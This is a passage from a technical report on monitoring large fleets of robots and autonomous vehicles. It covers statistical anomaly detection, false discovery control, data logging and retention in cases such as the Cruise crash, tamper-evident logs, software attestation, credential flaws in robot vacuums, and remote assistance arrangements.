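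Over the four years, 16 of the 19 buses deviated significantly on the coolant gauge. Maintenance records explain at least five of the cases with certainty, and many others ended with a repair that could have affected the gauge. Four of the explained cases were cooling fans stuck at full speed, several because liquid had leaked into an electronic control unit and caused a short circuit. A stuck fan uses 5–6% of the engine's power. The manufacturer had built no detector for the fault because it is hard to foresee. On another bus, the exhaust temperature deviated six months before an engine cylinder jammed and put the bus out of service for a month.

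The team also tried a method that learned each bus's normal behaviour from its first 200 days. Its warnings rose and fell with the winters and were similar across buses. Peer comparison avoided this because the cold affected the other buses too.

It did badly on air compressors, though. Some buses began to deviate from the fleet when the workshop fitted a new compressor. Rögnvaldsson and colleagues suggest that a new compressor may be stronger than the worn ones in the rest of the fleet, which would mean that the fleet's baseline reflected worn compressors.

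### Units that differ in age, task and place

Even vehicles of the same model on the same service differ in parts, manufacture and use. NASA's *Anomaly Detection in a Fleet of Systems* (2012) points out that these differences break a standard assumption of statistics and machine learning, that all the data are independent draws from one distribution. An operator can group similar units and compare them within each group, but *TARD* (2025), a study of fault detection under changing conditions, notes that this fails for a unit with no close match.

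Hierarchical models avoid the choice between one model for everyone and a separate one for each unit. As *Active learning for regression in engineering populations* (2024) explains, each unit gets its own model, but the parameters of the models are correlated, so information flows between units. In the simplest case, the estimate of a unit's normal level is a weighted average:

estimate = *w* × (the unit's own average) + (1 − *w*) × (the fleet's average)

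*w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of readings from the unit, σ is the standard deviation of its readings, and τ is the standard deviation between units. Suppose warehouse robots draw 10 amps on average, with τ at 0.5 and σ at 1. A new robot averages 11 amps over its first four daily readings. Its weight *w* is 0.5, so the model predicts 10.5 amps. If the robot still averages 11 after a hundred daily readings, *w* is 0.96 and the model predicts 10.96 amps, because the robot's own readings now count for much more than the fleet average.

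The analyst can instead compare each robot with a prediction based on its age, task and building, rather than with the fleet's average. This removes many false alarms but can also remove real ones. If bearings wear out with age, the model learns to predict a high current for an old robot and stops flagging its worn bearings.

Gorinevsky, Matthews and Martin, in *Aircraft Anomaly Detection using Performance Models Trained on Fleet Data*, applied a model of this type to 188 airliners and about half a million flights from 2010 and 2011. For aircraft *k* on flight *f* at moment *t*, it is

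*y* = *B*ₖ*x* + *a*ₖ𝒻 + *v*

where *y* is the aircraft's measured performance and *x* describes its flight conditions and controls. *B*ₖ holds the coefficients of that aircraft, *a*ₖ𝒻 is an offset for the flight, and *v* is whatever remains unexplained. The fitting procedure penalises an aircraft's coefficients for straying from the fleet's average and its offset for jumping between consecutive flights. An unusual *B*ₖ means that the aircraft differs from its peers, a drifting *a*ₖ𝒻 that it is changing, and a large *v* that something odd happened on one flight.

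The program found problems that the airline's existing thresholds had missed. One aircraft flew about 400 flights with its right elevator, a control surface on the tail, off by 1.5 degrees. On another, the acceleration readings deteriorated over 18 flights. But no aircraft stood out from the rest of the fleet. The fleet mixed two Airbus models, the A319 and the A320, and the A320's weight and thrust ranges are about 5% higher. Gorinevsky and colleagues think this difference may have widened the normal range so much that no aircraft could fall outside it. An obvious next step would be to compare each aircraft only with others of its model.

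### When events become more frequent

Some faults only make ordinary events more frequent. Suppose the example fleet has 20 unexplained stops in an average week, and the operator wants to know if the average rises to 25. The simplest check sets a limit on each week's count. With the limit at 35 stops, a false alarm occurs about once in 13 years. But after a real rise to 25, the check takes about 30 weeks on average to raise an alarm, because it doesn't combine counts from different weeks.

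The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, keeps the evidence. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give its update rule:

*W*ₙ = max{0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + log [*f*₁(*X*ₙ) / *f*₀(*X*ₙ)]}

Here *X*ₙ is the latest count, and *f*₀ and *f*₁ are its probabilities under the old and the new rate. If the stops occur independently, each one adds 0.223 to the score and each week subtracts 5. The score therefore falls by about 0.5 in a typical week at the old rate and rises by almost 0.6 in a typical week at the new rate. The sequential test for new releases uses the same score, except that here the score cannot fall below zero, so years of good driving do not offset a recent decline.

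The average time to a false alarm is at least *e*^*b* for an alarm threshold *b*. Setting *b* at 6.5 gives about 13 years, as before, but the method now detects the rise in about 11 weeks. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about four weeks to the delay.

Both rates must scale with exposure, because a fleet that grows by a quarter will average 25 stops a week instead of 20 even if the rate per robot hasn't changed.

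CUSUM suits weekly counts better than raw signals from a robot. The torque in a robot's joint, for example, jumps whenever the robot switches between waiting, moving and holding a load. Bonsergent-Brachet, Read and Abboud (2026) argue in *Geometric Attractor Monitoring* that standard change detection raises a false alarm at each of these jumps.

### Clusters in place and time

A problem in one district may hardly change the total number of events across the fleet. Scan statistics, which epidemiologists use to detect local outbreaks of disease, can detect such problems in vehicle fleets too. A program checks many combinations of a circle on the map and a run of consecutive days. For each combination, it compares the number of events with the number expected from the miles driven in that area and period, and it keeps the combination with the most surprising count.

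A monitoring program might find eight unexplained stops in one neighbourhood within two days, where the mileage predicts one. If the neighbourhood and dates had been chosen in advance, a cluster that large would occur by chance about once in 100,000 times. But a program that tries 10,000 combinations of place and time could find something equally rare in up to a tenth of its searches, even if nothing is wrong. To account for this, the program scatters all the recorded stops at random, in proportion to mileage, and records the most surprising cluster. It repeats this a thousand times and reports the real cluster only if it is more surprising than at least 95% of the random ones.

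A scan shows where and when a cluster occurred, but not what caused it. The seven Waymo cars that entered Bay Area construction zones on one day formed such a cluster, and engineers still had to find the cause. A scan also needs mileage broken down by street or district, which usually only operators have.

### Testing thousands of units at once

The eight false flags per reading come from testing 3,000 vehicles at once. An operator could raise the threshold to 4.3 standard deviations, which leaves a 5% chance of any false flag per reading, but this also hides real faults. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which presents a software package, argues that it is often more useful to ask what fraction of the alerts is false. The expected value of that fraction is the false discovery rate.

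The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the standard way to control the false discovery rate. For each unit, the program calculates a p-value, the probability that a healthy unit would give a reading at least as extreme as the one observed. It then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With *m* units and a target rate *q*, it finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most *kq*/*m*, and flags the first *k* units.

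The procedure becomes more sensitive when many units really do have problems. For 3,000 vehicles and a target of 10%, a vehicle that deviates alone must do so by about 4.15 standard deviations to be flagged. If 20 vehicles qualify together, 3.4 is enough, and about two of the 20 flags will be false.

The procedure handles one batch of readings, but a fleet reports every day. Suppose the operator repeats the procedure daily and one real fault occurs each month. Each day without faults has a 10% chance of at least one false flag, so about 35 days a year will have false flags, compared with 12 real faults. Around three quarters of the flags will be false, even though every daily test meets its 10% target.

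Online methods instead update an error budget as they go. In alpha-investing, each test uses some of the budget, and each flagged unit restores some. *e-GAI* (2025) is a recent method from this family. After a long quiet period, little of the budget may be left, which makes the program least sensitive just when the first fault in months appears. Some versions reduce this problem by giving old tests less weight over time.

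Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that any change detector with a finite average time to a false alarm has a false discovery rate of 100% in the worst case. This happens when no unit has changed and the operator acts on the first alarm, because every flagged unit is then a false discovery, even if the alarm took 10,000 readings to arrive.

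Dandapanthula and Ramdas limit the error per unit of monitoring time. An operator who accepts a 10% false discovery rate over 100 weeks sets the limit at 0.1% a week. If nothing changes, a false alarm then takes at least 1,000 weeks on average. In a fleet of 3,000 units, a single changed unit needs an evidence score of 3 million before the program identifies it, but if 30 units change together, a score of 100,000 each is enough. Dandapanthula and Ramdas add that identifying the changed units can take more evidence than raising a general alarm. This happens in the motor example, where the fleet's average is plainly wrong but no single vehicle is.

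### Training without collecting the raw data

Federated training lets a fleet train a shared model without a central store of telemetry, which can be expensive and intrusive, especially if it includes camera images. The raw data stay on the units. A server sends every unit the same model, and each unit trains it for a while on its own data and returns only the changed parameters. The server averages them, giving more weight to units with more data, then sends out the new model and repeats the cycle. Each unit can then use the model to score its own readings.

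Because units differ, an average model may suit none of them well. *A federated transfer learning framework* (2025) addresses this for electric-vehicle batteries in two stages. The first stage trains a shared model by exchanging parameters between batteries, and the second adapts it to each battery. The framework estimates how far a battery has aged, not whether it is behaving anomalously, but an anomaly detector could use the same two stages.

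Some methods need no repeated training rounds. Comparing the Swedish buses required only their histograms. The airliner regression needs only certain sums over each flight. These sums reduce 5 terabytes of recordings to about 50 megabytes and give the same fit as the full data. A neural network has no such summary, so it has to be trained in rounds.

Federated training does not solve shared faults, because if most units have the same defect while they train, the shared model learns to treat the defect as normal. Engineers also can't look at the raw data behind a flag unless the unit keeps a recording and sends it on request.

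### Two recent tests on robots and vehicles

For years, many learned detectors were autoencoders, neural networks that compress a signal and then reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error counts as an anomaly. Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues compared several autoencoders with a much simpler method, using up to three years of data from 21 robots in a car manufacturer's fleet of about 5,000. Sixteen of the robots stayed healthy and five broke down.

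For each joint, the simple method records the difference between the commanded and the measured torque five times a second. Every three consecutive values define a point in a three-dimensional grid with 100 divisions along each axis. During a healthy period, the program records which cells contain points. Later, it calculates the share of the last 5,000 points that fall in cells that were empty during the healthy period. This share is the joint's health indicator and should rise as the joint wears out.

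This simple method scored 0.70 on a combined score from 0 to 1, compared with 0.66 for a conventional statistical model and between 0.40 and 0.60 for the neural networks. Its lead over the statistical model is small compared with the variation between robots, so the main finding is that an operator doesn't need a neural network for this job. The method took only 0.28 seconds per recording.

The method would still be hard to use on the whole fleet. Judging by the published separation score, the average rise in a failing robot's indicator was only a little over three times the typical fluctuation in a healthy one. If those fluctuations follow a normal distribution, an alarm set at that level would wrongly flag about a dozen of the fleet's 30,000 joints at any moment, and it would miss failing robots whose indicator rose less than average. These figures are rough because they are based on only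 five failures. Engineers also have to recalibrate the method whenever they give a robot a new task. The team did not compare the robots with one another, and it considered pooling data from thousands of robots prohibitive at present because of storage costs and the state of the infrastructure.

*Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a detector that learns partly from people's feedback. It was developed for four driverless ground vehicles at the University of Stuttgart that park themselves on request with the help of software on a central server. On data held back for testing, the detector found 68% of the anomalies, compared with 64% for a simpler version. False alarms improved more, falling from 63% of all alarms to 29%. A study of four vehicles on a test site can show that feedback helps, but it provides little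 evidence of how a detector copes with thousands of different vehicles.

### Anomalies without faults, and faults without anomalies

Anomalies and faults only partly overlap. On 16 of the 188 airliners, the recorded weight was a hundred times too high for the first 20 to 60 minutes of some flights, apparently because of a data collection error rather than a problem with the aircraft. In a factory study at Ford, *A Data-Driven Framework for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems* (2026), experts inspected transmissions flagged by a statistical test and judged that some were not worth flagging.

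The reverse case, a failure that looks normal, is more dangerous. In *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025), Grambow, Fenner and colleagues deliberately caused failures in three laboratory tasks. Their detectors reliably recognised misaligned plugs and missing screws from the forces on the robot, but in polishing they reliably detected only severe failures. A robotaxi that rolls past a stopped school bus at 5 mph may also produce ordinary readings for speed, steering and motor temperature, and if every car has the same software release, the others will do the same.

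One reply is that an anomaly only has to be a good reason to inspect a machine. Peer comparison found a cooling fan with liquid in its control unit, a fault nobody would have written a rule for. Whether inspections are worth the effort depends on how many alarms people have to check. If a deviation repeatedly disappears after the same repair, the operator learns what it means and can label the next case. This requires better records than the Swedish workshops kept, since their database was used mainly for invoicing and some entries were dated months after the repair.

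The best way to catch faults that look normal is to state the system's requirements and check them directly. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) combines such rules with learned models. The models alone missed most cases of one wind condition and one sensor fault because the data resembled normal flight. With the rules added, the system detected about 94% of anomalies on average, but only 68% of actuator faults, probably because the loss of throttle was sometimes too slight. Anomaly detection can also catch some dangers that nobody knew to write a rule for, but an absence of alarms doesn't prove that the fleet is sound.

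### Where field evidence is missing

Researchers need confirmed faults to measure how well a detector works, but these are scarce. *Health feature extraction from battery energy storage system field fault data* (2026) notes that faults in service are rare and that their mechanism is generally unknown. Battery researchers have gone furthest in collecting them. *Public Battery Field Data* (2026) brings together 37 public data releases, with 957 labelled or reported faults in systems including electric cars, buses, industrial robots and satellites.

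Most studies remain small. *Cross-modal topology decodes battery faults from sparse voltage snapshots* (2026) uses 99 electric vehicles whose faults engineers confirmed during recalls or maintenance. *VBFDD-Agent for Electric Vehicle Battery Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) has 5.5 million records, but they come from ten vehicles over about six months. Larger datasets can have other limits. *SynForceNet* (2026) cites a battery-warning study with 10,154 vehicles and 21,175 charging sequences, or about two per vehicle, which is too few to compare a vehicle with its own past. *Battery Fault* covers 1,000 electric vehicles but combines real recordings with data from a generative model.

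Public data on mobile robots are scarcer still. *Autonomous mobile robot operations logistics* (2026) covers nine shifts of about 150 jobs each, recorded in a laboratory with what appears to be a single robot. Robotaxi companies report crashes and recalls, but they have not published how many anomalies their monitoring flags or how many of those prove to be faults. To judge such a system, an outsider would need the hours of operation, the number of flags and the number of those flags confirmed as faults. They would also need the number of faults found some other way, such as through a passenger's complaint or a police citation, because only that figure shows what the detector missed.

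## Logs, telemetry and proof of which software is running

When a detector flags a car, or someone reports a problem the detectors missed, engineers have to work out what happened from the data the car recorded. That data passes through several steps before it reaches them, and each step can lose some of it. The engineers also need to know which software release the car was running and whether anyone has altered the data since it was recorded.

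### From the sensor to the investigator

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how the company dealt with regulators afterwards, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's findings with California's utilities commission. The findings show in unusual detail what happened to the car's recordings that night.

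A unit's sensors first write to a buffer, which keeps the latest data and overwrites the oldest. *Building A Multi-Sensor Platform For Autonomous Driving Research* (2026) describes a test vehicle whose cameras produced about 25 gigabits a second. Its builders needed storage that could write faster than that, or the buffer would have overflowed and the recording would have lost frames.

A trigger is a rule that saves part of the buffer after an event such as a collision. According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel findings, the Cruise car sent a three-second clip at once and a 14-second clip three minutes later, but neither showed the dragging. The rest of the recording stayed on the car, which didn't reach a Cruise depot until 1:30 a.m., after the police released it. By then the company had published a press statement that didn't mention the dragging, and its communications staff had drafted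 a note telling reporters that the car stopped immediately after the impact.

Each record also needs an accurate time. The cameras on one vehicle can have different delays, which engineers have to measure and correct. Clocks on different vehicles have to agree. A car at 40 mph travels about nine metres in half a second, so if two cars' clocks differ by half a second, their logs may show them entering a junction in the wrong order.

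A recording is of little use until someone can find it. Cruise's full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system didn't notify staff until 6:28, after it had processed all the car's other data. At 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash, an engineer told colleagues he had worked out from remote-assistance data that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. The car's fault labels could have misled anyone searching the data. Its software had diagnosed a failed wheel-speed sensor and stopped the car early, but one wheel was actually spinning against the pedestrian's leg.

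Retention can fail even after a successful upload. In April 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed a woman and badly injured her boyfriend in Florida. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded a recording of what its cameras had detected. The server confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla later said it didn't have the recording. In 2024 a hacker working for the victims' lawyers found it within minutes in a copy of the car's memory, together with the server's confirmation. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the central copy, but Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers all along. The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld it on purpose. A safer system would delete the car's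 copy only after testing that staff can retrieve the central one.

A company may also hold evidence of a crash without noticing it. NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla's late crash reports. Tesla blamed the delays on a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. In a later letter, NHTSA asked how employees had discovered the crashes that Tesla attributed to an "Internal Data Process Review".

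A good system also records who queries it and what they view. More than 100 Cruise employees opened the incident database from 5:11 a.m. onwards. It contained photographs showing that the car had moved after the impact, but the database could not show who had viewed them, so Quinn Emanuel could not establish who had learned of the dragging from them.

### Why 3,000 vehicles cannot upload everything

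An automated vehicle generates about 10 gigabytes of data a minute, or 1.3 gigabits a second, according to *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (Horváth, Markó and Unger, 2026). That figure is moderate, since a single camera produces between 0.5 and 1.8 gigabits a second, according to *TURBO* (2025).

At 10 gigabytes a minute, a vehicle in the example fleet records 12 terabytes in a 20-hour day. The whole fleet records 36 petabytes a day, or about 13 exabytes (13 billion gigabytes) a year.

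If the mobile network gave each vehicle a steady upload speed of 50 megabits a second, one day's recordings would take 22 days to send. Leaving out lidar, which measures distances with laser light, would shorten the upload considerably. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) found that lidar accounts for 78% of the data a typical automated vehicle streams. But investigators would lose the most direct record of how far away everything was. Short-range radio to other vehicles or roadside stations is also too slow. *Statistical Analysis and End-to-End Performance Evaluation of Traffic Models for Automotive Data* (2025) notes that the usual standards offer a few tens of megabits a second, while one raw lidar stream needs about 240.

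None of this depends on the size of the fleet, because a single car could not upload everything over the mobile network either. But engineers with one test car can copy its disk in the evening, while the operator of the example fleet would have to copy 3,000 disks in the four hours a day when the vehicles are switched off, which takes 20 terabits a second. Storing thirty days of recordings, at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, would then cost about $22 million a month, or more than $12 per ride.

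Most of the data therefore never leave the vehicle and are soon lost. A 4-terabyte buffer fills in less than seven hours, so if engineers learn of a fault the next morning, the recording is gone unless something saved it.

### Summaries, triggers and random samples

The telemetry that requires the least data is a continuous summary, such as speeds, temperatures and event counts. Microsoft's *Fleet Intelligence*, a design for monitoring robot fleets, is built around summaries. A program on each robot collects health data and measurements of how its AI model is performing, and a message service carries them to the cloud, where staff can search them, view them on dashboards and set alerts. If each unit sent one kilobyte a second, the example fleet would send 216 gigabytes a day, compared with the 36 petabytes it records. Summaries cover every unit all the time, but they contain only the measurements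 that the designers chose beforehand, so a record of speed and braking doesn't show whether there was a school bus in front of the car.

Triggered recordings keep full detail, but only of events that match a rule. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) shows how much a trigger can miss. Tesla received data mainly from crashes that set off airbags, seat-belt tensioners or similar explosive devices. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police report. Tensioners can fire without airbags, so Tesla may have received data from a somewhat larger share, but it probably still missed most crashes. Even a severe crash could go unreported if the car had no mobile signal or the impact broke its antenna. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot switched on that Tesla had not learned about through telemetry.

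Those cars belonged to private owners, whereas a robotaxi company would usually notice damage when a car returned to the depot. But a car that drives past a stopped school bus comes back undamaged, without having braked hard or reported a fault. A trigger will save that recording only if someone has already anticipated the problem.

Random sampling doesn't depend on anyone's foresight. Suppose each vehicle uploads a random 0.1% of its recordings. That is 12 gigabytes a day, which takes about half an hour to send. The operator receives some 10,800 clips of 20 seconds each, or 60 hours of driving a day. If a brief failure that nobody anticipated occurs at a steady rate, the chance of catching it looks like this:

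| Failure occurs once in | Occurrences in the fleet per day | Time for a 95% chance that a sample includes one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 600 | 5 days |
| 1,000 hours | 60 | 50 days |
| 10,000 hours | 6 | 16 months |
| 100,000 hours | 0.6 | 14 years |

Random sampling therefore helps catch unforeseen failures only if they are fairly common or long-lasting. A failure that lasts a minute is about four times as likely to appear in a clip as a momentary one. Someone also has to recognise the failure, and watching 60 hours of video a day takes between seven and eight shifts.

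The samples would have done little to reveal Waymo's school bus defect. Even if violations were ten times as common as citations, the example fleet would have needed about two years for a 95% chance of recording a violation. Sampling by situation would work better. The operator could save every encounter with a stopped school bus, whatever the car did next, and check a random selection of them. To do this, the operator only has to know that school buses matter and doesn't have to guess how the software will mishandle them.

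Reviewers can also use random samples to estimate how much a trigger misses. If they find 20 near-collisions in random clips and the trigger fired for 14 of them, it catches about 70% of near-collisions. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Most operators don't publish an estimate of how much their triggers catch.

### Event recorders and the ethical black box

Rules and standards set a minimum for some of these recordings:

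| | Records | Mainly for | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, braking, seat belts and airbags in the seconds around a crash | Crash investigators | US rule Part 563; UN Regulation 160 |
| Data storage system for automated driving | When the system was switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or failed | Anyone who has to establish whether the driver or the system was in control | UN Regulation 157 |
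| Ethical black box | Sensor data, internal state and decisions, if possible with reasons | Investigators of accidents involving robots | A draft open standard that no law requires |

The event data recorder is the oldest of these devices and comes in ordinary cars. The European Union requires one in new cars. The United States does not, but it specifies what a recorder must capture if a carmaker installs one. In December 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule extending the minimum recording of driving before a crash from five seconds to 20. The recorder saves data when an airbag deploys or the car's speed changes abruptly, so hitting a pedestrian may not trigger it.

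The UN rule on automated driving came into force in 2021 for cars that can stay in their lane on a motorway without the driver's attention. It requires a list of time-stamped events rather than sensor data. The United States is not a party to the agreement behind the UN rules. With a driverless robotaxi, investigators also already know that the software was in control, and want to know why it did what it did.

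Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed the ethical black box in 2017 to answer that kind of question for all types of robots. With colleagues, they published a draft standard for social robots in 2022. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is a transcript of each agent's steps.

In the Cruise crash, an event data recorder might have shown the braking, if it had triggered. A list of events would have shown that the car began a minimal-risk manoeuvre after a collision. Only something like the black box would have shown how the software classified the pedestrian when it decided to pull over.

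### Logs that reveal tampering

An operator usually holds the only complete log of its own accidents, so outsiders may want proof that nobody has edited it. For this, engineers use a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character in the record gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second record with the same fingerprint.

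In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the new record *e* and the previous fingerprint:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means the two are joined end to end. If someone alters record 500, fingerprint 500 changes, and so does every later fingerprint. An outsider who kept fingerprint 1,000 can recompute the chain and detect the change. But an operator that holds every copy can alter a record and recompute everything after it. It can also cut off the end of the log, which leaves a shorter but still valid chain. The operator therefore has to give the latest fingerprint to someone else at regular intervals.

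Checking one record in a chain can mean recomputing millions of others. A Merkle tree avoids this. A program takes the fingerprints of all records, joins them in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until a single fingerprint, the root, remains. To show that a record belongs to the log, the operator supplies the record and one neighbouring fingerprint from each level. If every vehicle in the example fleet writes one record a second, the fleet produces 216 million records a day. The proof for any one of them is 28 fingerprints, less than a kilobyte in total.

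Neither structure can restore a deleted recording, though a deposited root can reveal that it is missing. They also can't show that a record was true when the car wrote it, so the Cruise car's false diagnosis of a broken sensor would have passed every check.

Privacy is a strong objection to keeping more recordings. Robotaxis film people who never agreed to it, and random sampling makes this worse because most of the clips it saves show ordinary streets where nothing went wrong. Operators can blur faces before upload and delete clips after a few weeks, but blurring may hide whether a pedestrian had seen the car. Tamper-evident logs still allow deletion, because an operator can erase a video and keep its hash, so the rest of the log can still be checked. If a record is short enough to guess from its hash, the program should add a random number before hashing it.

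Protecting privacy can also delay finding a fault. After the Cruise crash, a contractor photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. The company told him to bring in his phone instead of uploading the pictures to the usual channel. He believed this was to protect the pedestrian's privacy. The pictures reached the incident database at 2:23 a.m., about four hours after he arrived at the scene. A restricted channel for sensitive images would have protected her privacy just as well without the delay.

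### Proving which software is loaded

A unit can report its own software version, but if someone has tampered with it, the report may be false. Attestation relies on a small protected part of the unit that ordinary software cannot alter. Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ESAU*, describe a common version that uses a security chip:

1. As the unit starts, it computes a fingerprint of each piece of software. The chip adds each one to a register by replacing the old value with *H*(old value ‖ fingerprint). Software can add to the register, but it cannot set it to a value of its choice.
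2. The verifier, usually the operator's server, sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs the register's value together with the random number, using a key that never leaves it.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the value with the one that the approved release should produce.

The random number stops an intruder from recording a good reply and sending it again later.

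The unit's part took about half a second on a small computer with such a chip. The chip costs between 20 and 80 cents in bulk, which adds little to the price of a robotaxi, although installing the chips and managing their keys costs more. The 3,000 vehicles in the example fleet can all reply at the same time. A laptop checks one signature of a common type in 0.07 milliseconds, so it could check all 3,000 in about a fifth of a second.

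The operator then knows which cars missed an update and can assign each mile to the right release, which is needed for the statistics on new releases. For this to work, the fingerprint has to cover everything that affects behaviour, including maps, settings and neural network parameters.

A correct reply shows only what the unit had loaded at the time of the check, and an intruder may alter the software just afterwards. Hsu and colleagues suggest a full check every 30 to 60 minutes, with each unit inspecting its own register every two to five seconds and reporting any change. A fingerprint of the stored program will not reveal attacks that change only the order in which its instructions run.

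Attestation also doesn't show that the software behaves well. Any Waymo car that drove past a school bus because of the August 2025 defect was running exactly the software the company had installed, so it would have passed attestation.

### Checking a swarm along a tree

The operator of a drone swarm may be unable to query each drone directly, because some can communicate only with their neighbours. *SEDA* (Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, 2015) presented the first attestation scheme for such swarms. The verifier sends a challenge to one device, which passes a request to its neighbours. They pass it on in turn, so the devices form a tree.

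Every device sends its parent a fingerprint of its software, protected by a secret key they share. The parent checks the fingerprint against the correct one, which is listed in a certificate. It counts how many of the devices below it have replied and how many have passed, and sends both totals up the tree. The device at the top signs the final totals. The verifier checks this one signature and accepts the swarm if every device has replied and passed.

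Devices on the same level work in parallel, so the time depends mainly on the number of levels. If each device has two others below it, a thousand devices need about ten levels and a million need about twenty. Asokan and colleagues simulated swarms of up to a million devices, and the time grew with the logarithm of the number of devices. *SEDAT* (2021) describes the result as a matter of seconds, but the time depends on the processor. The formula in *SEDA* gives about half a second for a million devices' calculations on the faster of the two processors it considers, and more than a minute on the slower one. Most of that longer time goes to computing the first device's signature.

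Hsu and colleagues simulated a full check of 100,000 devices with security chips, arranged in a tree. It took 3.2 seconds with two devices below each parent and 1.7 seconds with eight. This was slower than *SEDA* in the same simulation because operations on the chip are slow. The times may be optimistic, because a single path of only five levels took 5.3 seconds in another of the team's tests, and a tree of 100,000 devices with two below each parent has about 17 levels.

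Movement is the harder problem for drones. *PADS* (2018) points out that *SEDA* requires all devices to stay connected throughout the check. *ERASMUS* (2017) proposes that devices measure their own software on a schedule and store the results for later collection, which also makes it harder for malicious software to enter and leave undetected between checks. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes one of the protocols designed for drones, which handles changing swarms and has each drone first compare its own software with a known good version.

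Combining replies also hides the state of individual devices, as *Remote Attestation* (2021) notes. *SEDA* treats a silent device as compromised, and in a large fleet some device is nearly always out of contact, so a yes-or-no answer for the whole fleet would be nearly useless. The totals are more useful, since 2,997 passes out of 3,000 suggests a few lost connections. *SEDA* can also list the devices that failed, but this makes its messages longer.

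Asokan and colleagues suggest checking only a random sample of a very large swarm. With more than 100,000 devices, checking about 9% is enough to estimate the share of sound devices to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. Sampling is useful for tracking an update's progress but protects poorly against an intruder, because it has a 91% chance of missing a single altered device.

### One credential, thousands of robots

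Fleets often send telemetry and receive commands over the same connection. In February 2026, a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. The credential for his own robot gave him access to nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). He reported the flaw and said he had not exploited it.

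DJI replied that it had always encrypted the connections. DroneXL (2026) calls this true but irrelevant. Encryption protected the data in transit to the server, but the server didn't restrict what a logged-in user could read. According to DroneDJ (2026), DJI also says it found the flaw itself in late January, before two outside researchers reported it. Shortly after a DJI spokesperson told The Verge that the company had fixed the problem, Azdoufal showed that he could still see thousands of vacuums. DroneXL explains that DJI had not yet applied its first patch everywhere.

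Other makers have had similar problems. In July, *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026) described a flaw in Shark vacuums that let anyone with one stolen certificate run commands on other machines in the same cloud region. A researcher had reported the flaw in March, but it was still open in July. In October, TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) described another problem Azdoufal had found, which exposed 13 million conversations with small companion robots.

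These consumer products show how a common-cause failure can arise from a permission, though they don't show that robotaxi companies make the same mistakes. The number of robots at risk depended on how many the credential could access, and that number grew automatically with each new customer.

The most direct remedy is to separate permissions, so that a robot's credential gives access only to that robot. Reading telemetry, sending commands and installing software should each require a different credential. Hsu and colleagues go further by giving the owner and the cloud service separate keys and making the device require both, so a dishonest administrator or a thief with the service's key cannot get in alone.

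Uptane, a framework for secure software updates in cars, uses two servers to check each new release. One holds a signed list of all genuine releases, and its most important signing keys stay offline. The other, which has to be online, tells each car which release to install. The car installs that release only if it matches the signed list. An intruder who takes over the online server can send a car the wrong genuine release, but cannot make it accept malicious software. Cars also refuse releases older than the one they have, so an operator that wants to roll back must sign the old software again as a new release.

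Signed updates would not have protected the Romo owners, because nobody had to install software to access their robots. Signing also doesn't stop a defective release, because the operator signs that too.

Fleet-wide commands are harder to protect because an operator sometimes needs them quickly, as Waymo did after the April flood. Anyone who misused them could stop every car in traffic. An operator could let one employee stop a few dozen vehicles an hour and require a second person's key for anything larger. This would add a few minutes' delay in a real emergency, but someone with a single stolen credential could no longer halt the fleet.

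## Human supervisors responsible for many units

Few employees need the power to command a whole fleet. Most workers who help robotaxis on the road deal with one vehicle at a time, often for only a few seconds. A small team can serve thousands of vehicles this way, as long as the vehicles need help at different times. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars requested help faster than its staff could respond.

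### Driving, advising and watching

In remote driving, a person steers and brakes the vehicle over a network. In remote assistance, the person only gives information or advice, and the vehicle keeps controlling itself. In continuous watching, the person follows the camera images of one or more vehicles without waiting for a request, and steps in when they see a problem.

In February and March 2026, seven companies described their arrangements in letters to Edward Markey, a US senator. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that its staff can only advise a truck, and that the truck follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Most of the other accounts are similar:

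| Company | Advice on request | Remote driving | Where the staff work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Yes | No | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | Yes | No | Michigan |
| Motional | Yes | No | Nevada |
| Nuro | Yes | No | United States |
| Tesla | Yes | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Texas, California |
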